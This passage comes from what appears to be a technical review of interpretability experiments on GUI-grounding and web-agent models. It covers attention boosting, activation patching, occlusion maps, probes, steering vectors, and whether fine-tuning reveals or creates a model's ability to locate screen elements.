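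The experiment is more relevant to TAG's first step, in which the model describes the target element. No one seems to have tested whether redirecting gaze heads to the Gallery icon would make the model write "Gallery" instead of "Camera". If it did, the final click would probably change as well.

### Interventions on clicks

*One Forward Beats Two* (2026) describes an intervention on grounding itself. The method finds a region that receives strong attention in the model's middle layers, then adds a positive number to the attention scores of tokens inside the region and a negative number to the scores of those outside. In the earlier example of four visual tokens with scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0, raising the third score by 1 and lowering the others by 1 would increase the third token's weight from about 0.04 to 0.24.

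The paper's control is to boost random tokens by the same total amount. A larger gain from boosting the attended region would show that the region contains information the model can use to write coordinates, but not how much the model relied on it in an ordinary run, because boosting the region also suppresses the rest of the screen, much as a crop does.

The most informative experiment would direct the model's attention to a wrong element, such as the Gallery icon. If the model then consistently wrote that icon's coordinates, this would show that attention controls the click. No such test seems to have been published.

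Activation patching could provide similar evidence. Researchers would run the model on one screenshot with two instructions, "open the camera" and "open the gallery", then copy the output of selected heads from the camera run into the gallery run. Suppose the Camera button's horizontal coordinate starts with 2 and the Gallery icon's with 7. The measure would be the difference between the model's scores for the two digits:

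$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}(2) - \text{logit}(7).$$

If copying the heads raised this difference nearly to its level in the camera run, those heads would be passing on information that moves the click. Copying random heads instead would show whether the choice of heads mattered. The test would also give a result for each screenshot, not just an average, and explaining a particular click requires such a result.

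Researchers can also change the screenshot instead of the model's attention. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *BAMI*, hid random parts of each screenshot 300 times and recorded where a trained grounder, TianXi-Action-7B, clicked. This took about 20 minutes per screenshot on one graphics card. They estimated that Shapley values, a standard measure of each region's contribution to the output, would take about ten hours to calculate.

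They used the resulting maps to sort 50 of the model's errors on ScreenSpot-Pro:

| Type of error | Errors |
|---|---|
| Confusion with a similar or misleading element | 27 |
| Right element, but imprecise click | 10 |
| No sign that the model recognised the target | 7 |
| Other | 6 |

These maps have an advantage over attention maps because they record the model's actual clicks. If the clicks jump between two buttons when small parts of the screen disappear, the model was probably close to choosing either one. But the maps don't show why the model clicks where it does. The model might click the Camera button because of a label beside it, and the map would highlight only the button. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare their maps with attention maps, so we don't know how often the two agree.

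An attention map might also miss errors that arise when the model writes the coordinates. During training, writing 189 instead of 789 counts as one wrong digit, whereas writing 801 counts as three, even though 801 is only 12 pixels away and 189 is 600. A model could therefore attend to the right button and still write a point on the other side of the screen. The map would then be correct but would not explain the click.

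### When reading and steering disagree

A study of a text-only web agent shows that readable information can be hard to turn into an explanation. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a list of the actions available on each web page. In 32.6% of 2,071 steps, the model wrote an action that wasn't on the list, such as typing into a search box that didn't exist.

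A linear probe trained on the model's vectors at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, predicted these errors fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80. AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random error above a random valid action, so guessing gives 0.5. This result resembles the claim that a grounding model selects its target during prefill.

Changing attention heads and feed-forward layers, the other main components of the model, helped very little. The best combination strengthened all the heads in layer 22, where attention differed most between valid and invented actions. It corrected 8.9% of the errors and turned 2.4% of the valid actions into errors. So heads whose attention differs between right and wrong answers don't necessarily control the outcome.

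Pushing the model's vectors in a direction found by a probe worked much better, correcting 85% of the errors while making 7% of the valid actions wrong. But the effect shrank substantially when Aghzal and colleagues changed the action list from JSON to a numbered list, so the direction evidently depended on the format as well as on the tendency to invent elements.

Their tests also show why removing information can mislead. When they corrupted the action list, the model often still chose the same element because it had used that element in an earlier step and could copy it from the history. The model may still have relied on the list when it was intact. Similarly, hiding the text on a Camera button might leave the click unchanged because the icon alone is enough.

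Aghzal and colleagues found it difficult to use activation patching on agents because two steps of a task rarely differ in only one respect. When they removed the valid action the model had chosen, it invented an action in only 38% of cases. Single clicks are easier to study because researchers can keep the screenshot fixed and change only the instruction.

### Does training reveal the ability or create it?

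Zhou and colleagues argue that light training can "trigger" a grounding ability the model already has. The best evidence is that the ScreenSpot-Pro score for plain averaged attention rises from 3.6% without training to 37.5% after only 45,000 training examples.

In the same experiment, GUI-Actor reached 36.0% with the same 45,000 examples, although its new attention module had to learn the task from scratch. On ScreenSpot-v2, GUI-Actor was slightly ahead, at 87.4% against 86.9%. If the existing heads already held a good map that training only had to uncover, they should have had a bigger advantage over a new module. However, both methods start from the same pretrained model, so its vectors may already have contained the location, and training could then have taught either the old heads or the new module to read it.

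Adding training data beyond the first 45,000 examples greatly improved GUI-AIMA's accuracy on icons but hardly changed its accuracy on text. This suggests that the model already had an ability to find text, which training quickly brought out, but had to learn much of what it needed to find icons.

The effect also depends on the model. The full method, again with 45,000 examples, raised ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy from 12.2% to 16.0% for InternVL3.5-2B and from 18.1% to 19.9% for InternVL3.5-4B, compared with a rise from 16.1% to 43.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Either the InternVL models had less existing ability to locate interface elements, or this kind of training was worse at bringing it out.

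None of these experiments can fully separate the two explanations, because Zhou and colleagues trained all of the model's parameters. A better test would freeze the model and learn only one weight for each of its 576 heads. The attention maps would then stay as they were before training, so high accuracy on new screenshots would show that the maps already contained the location.
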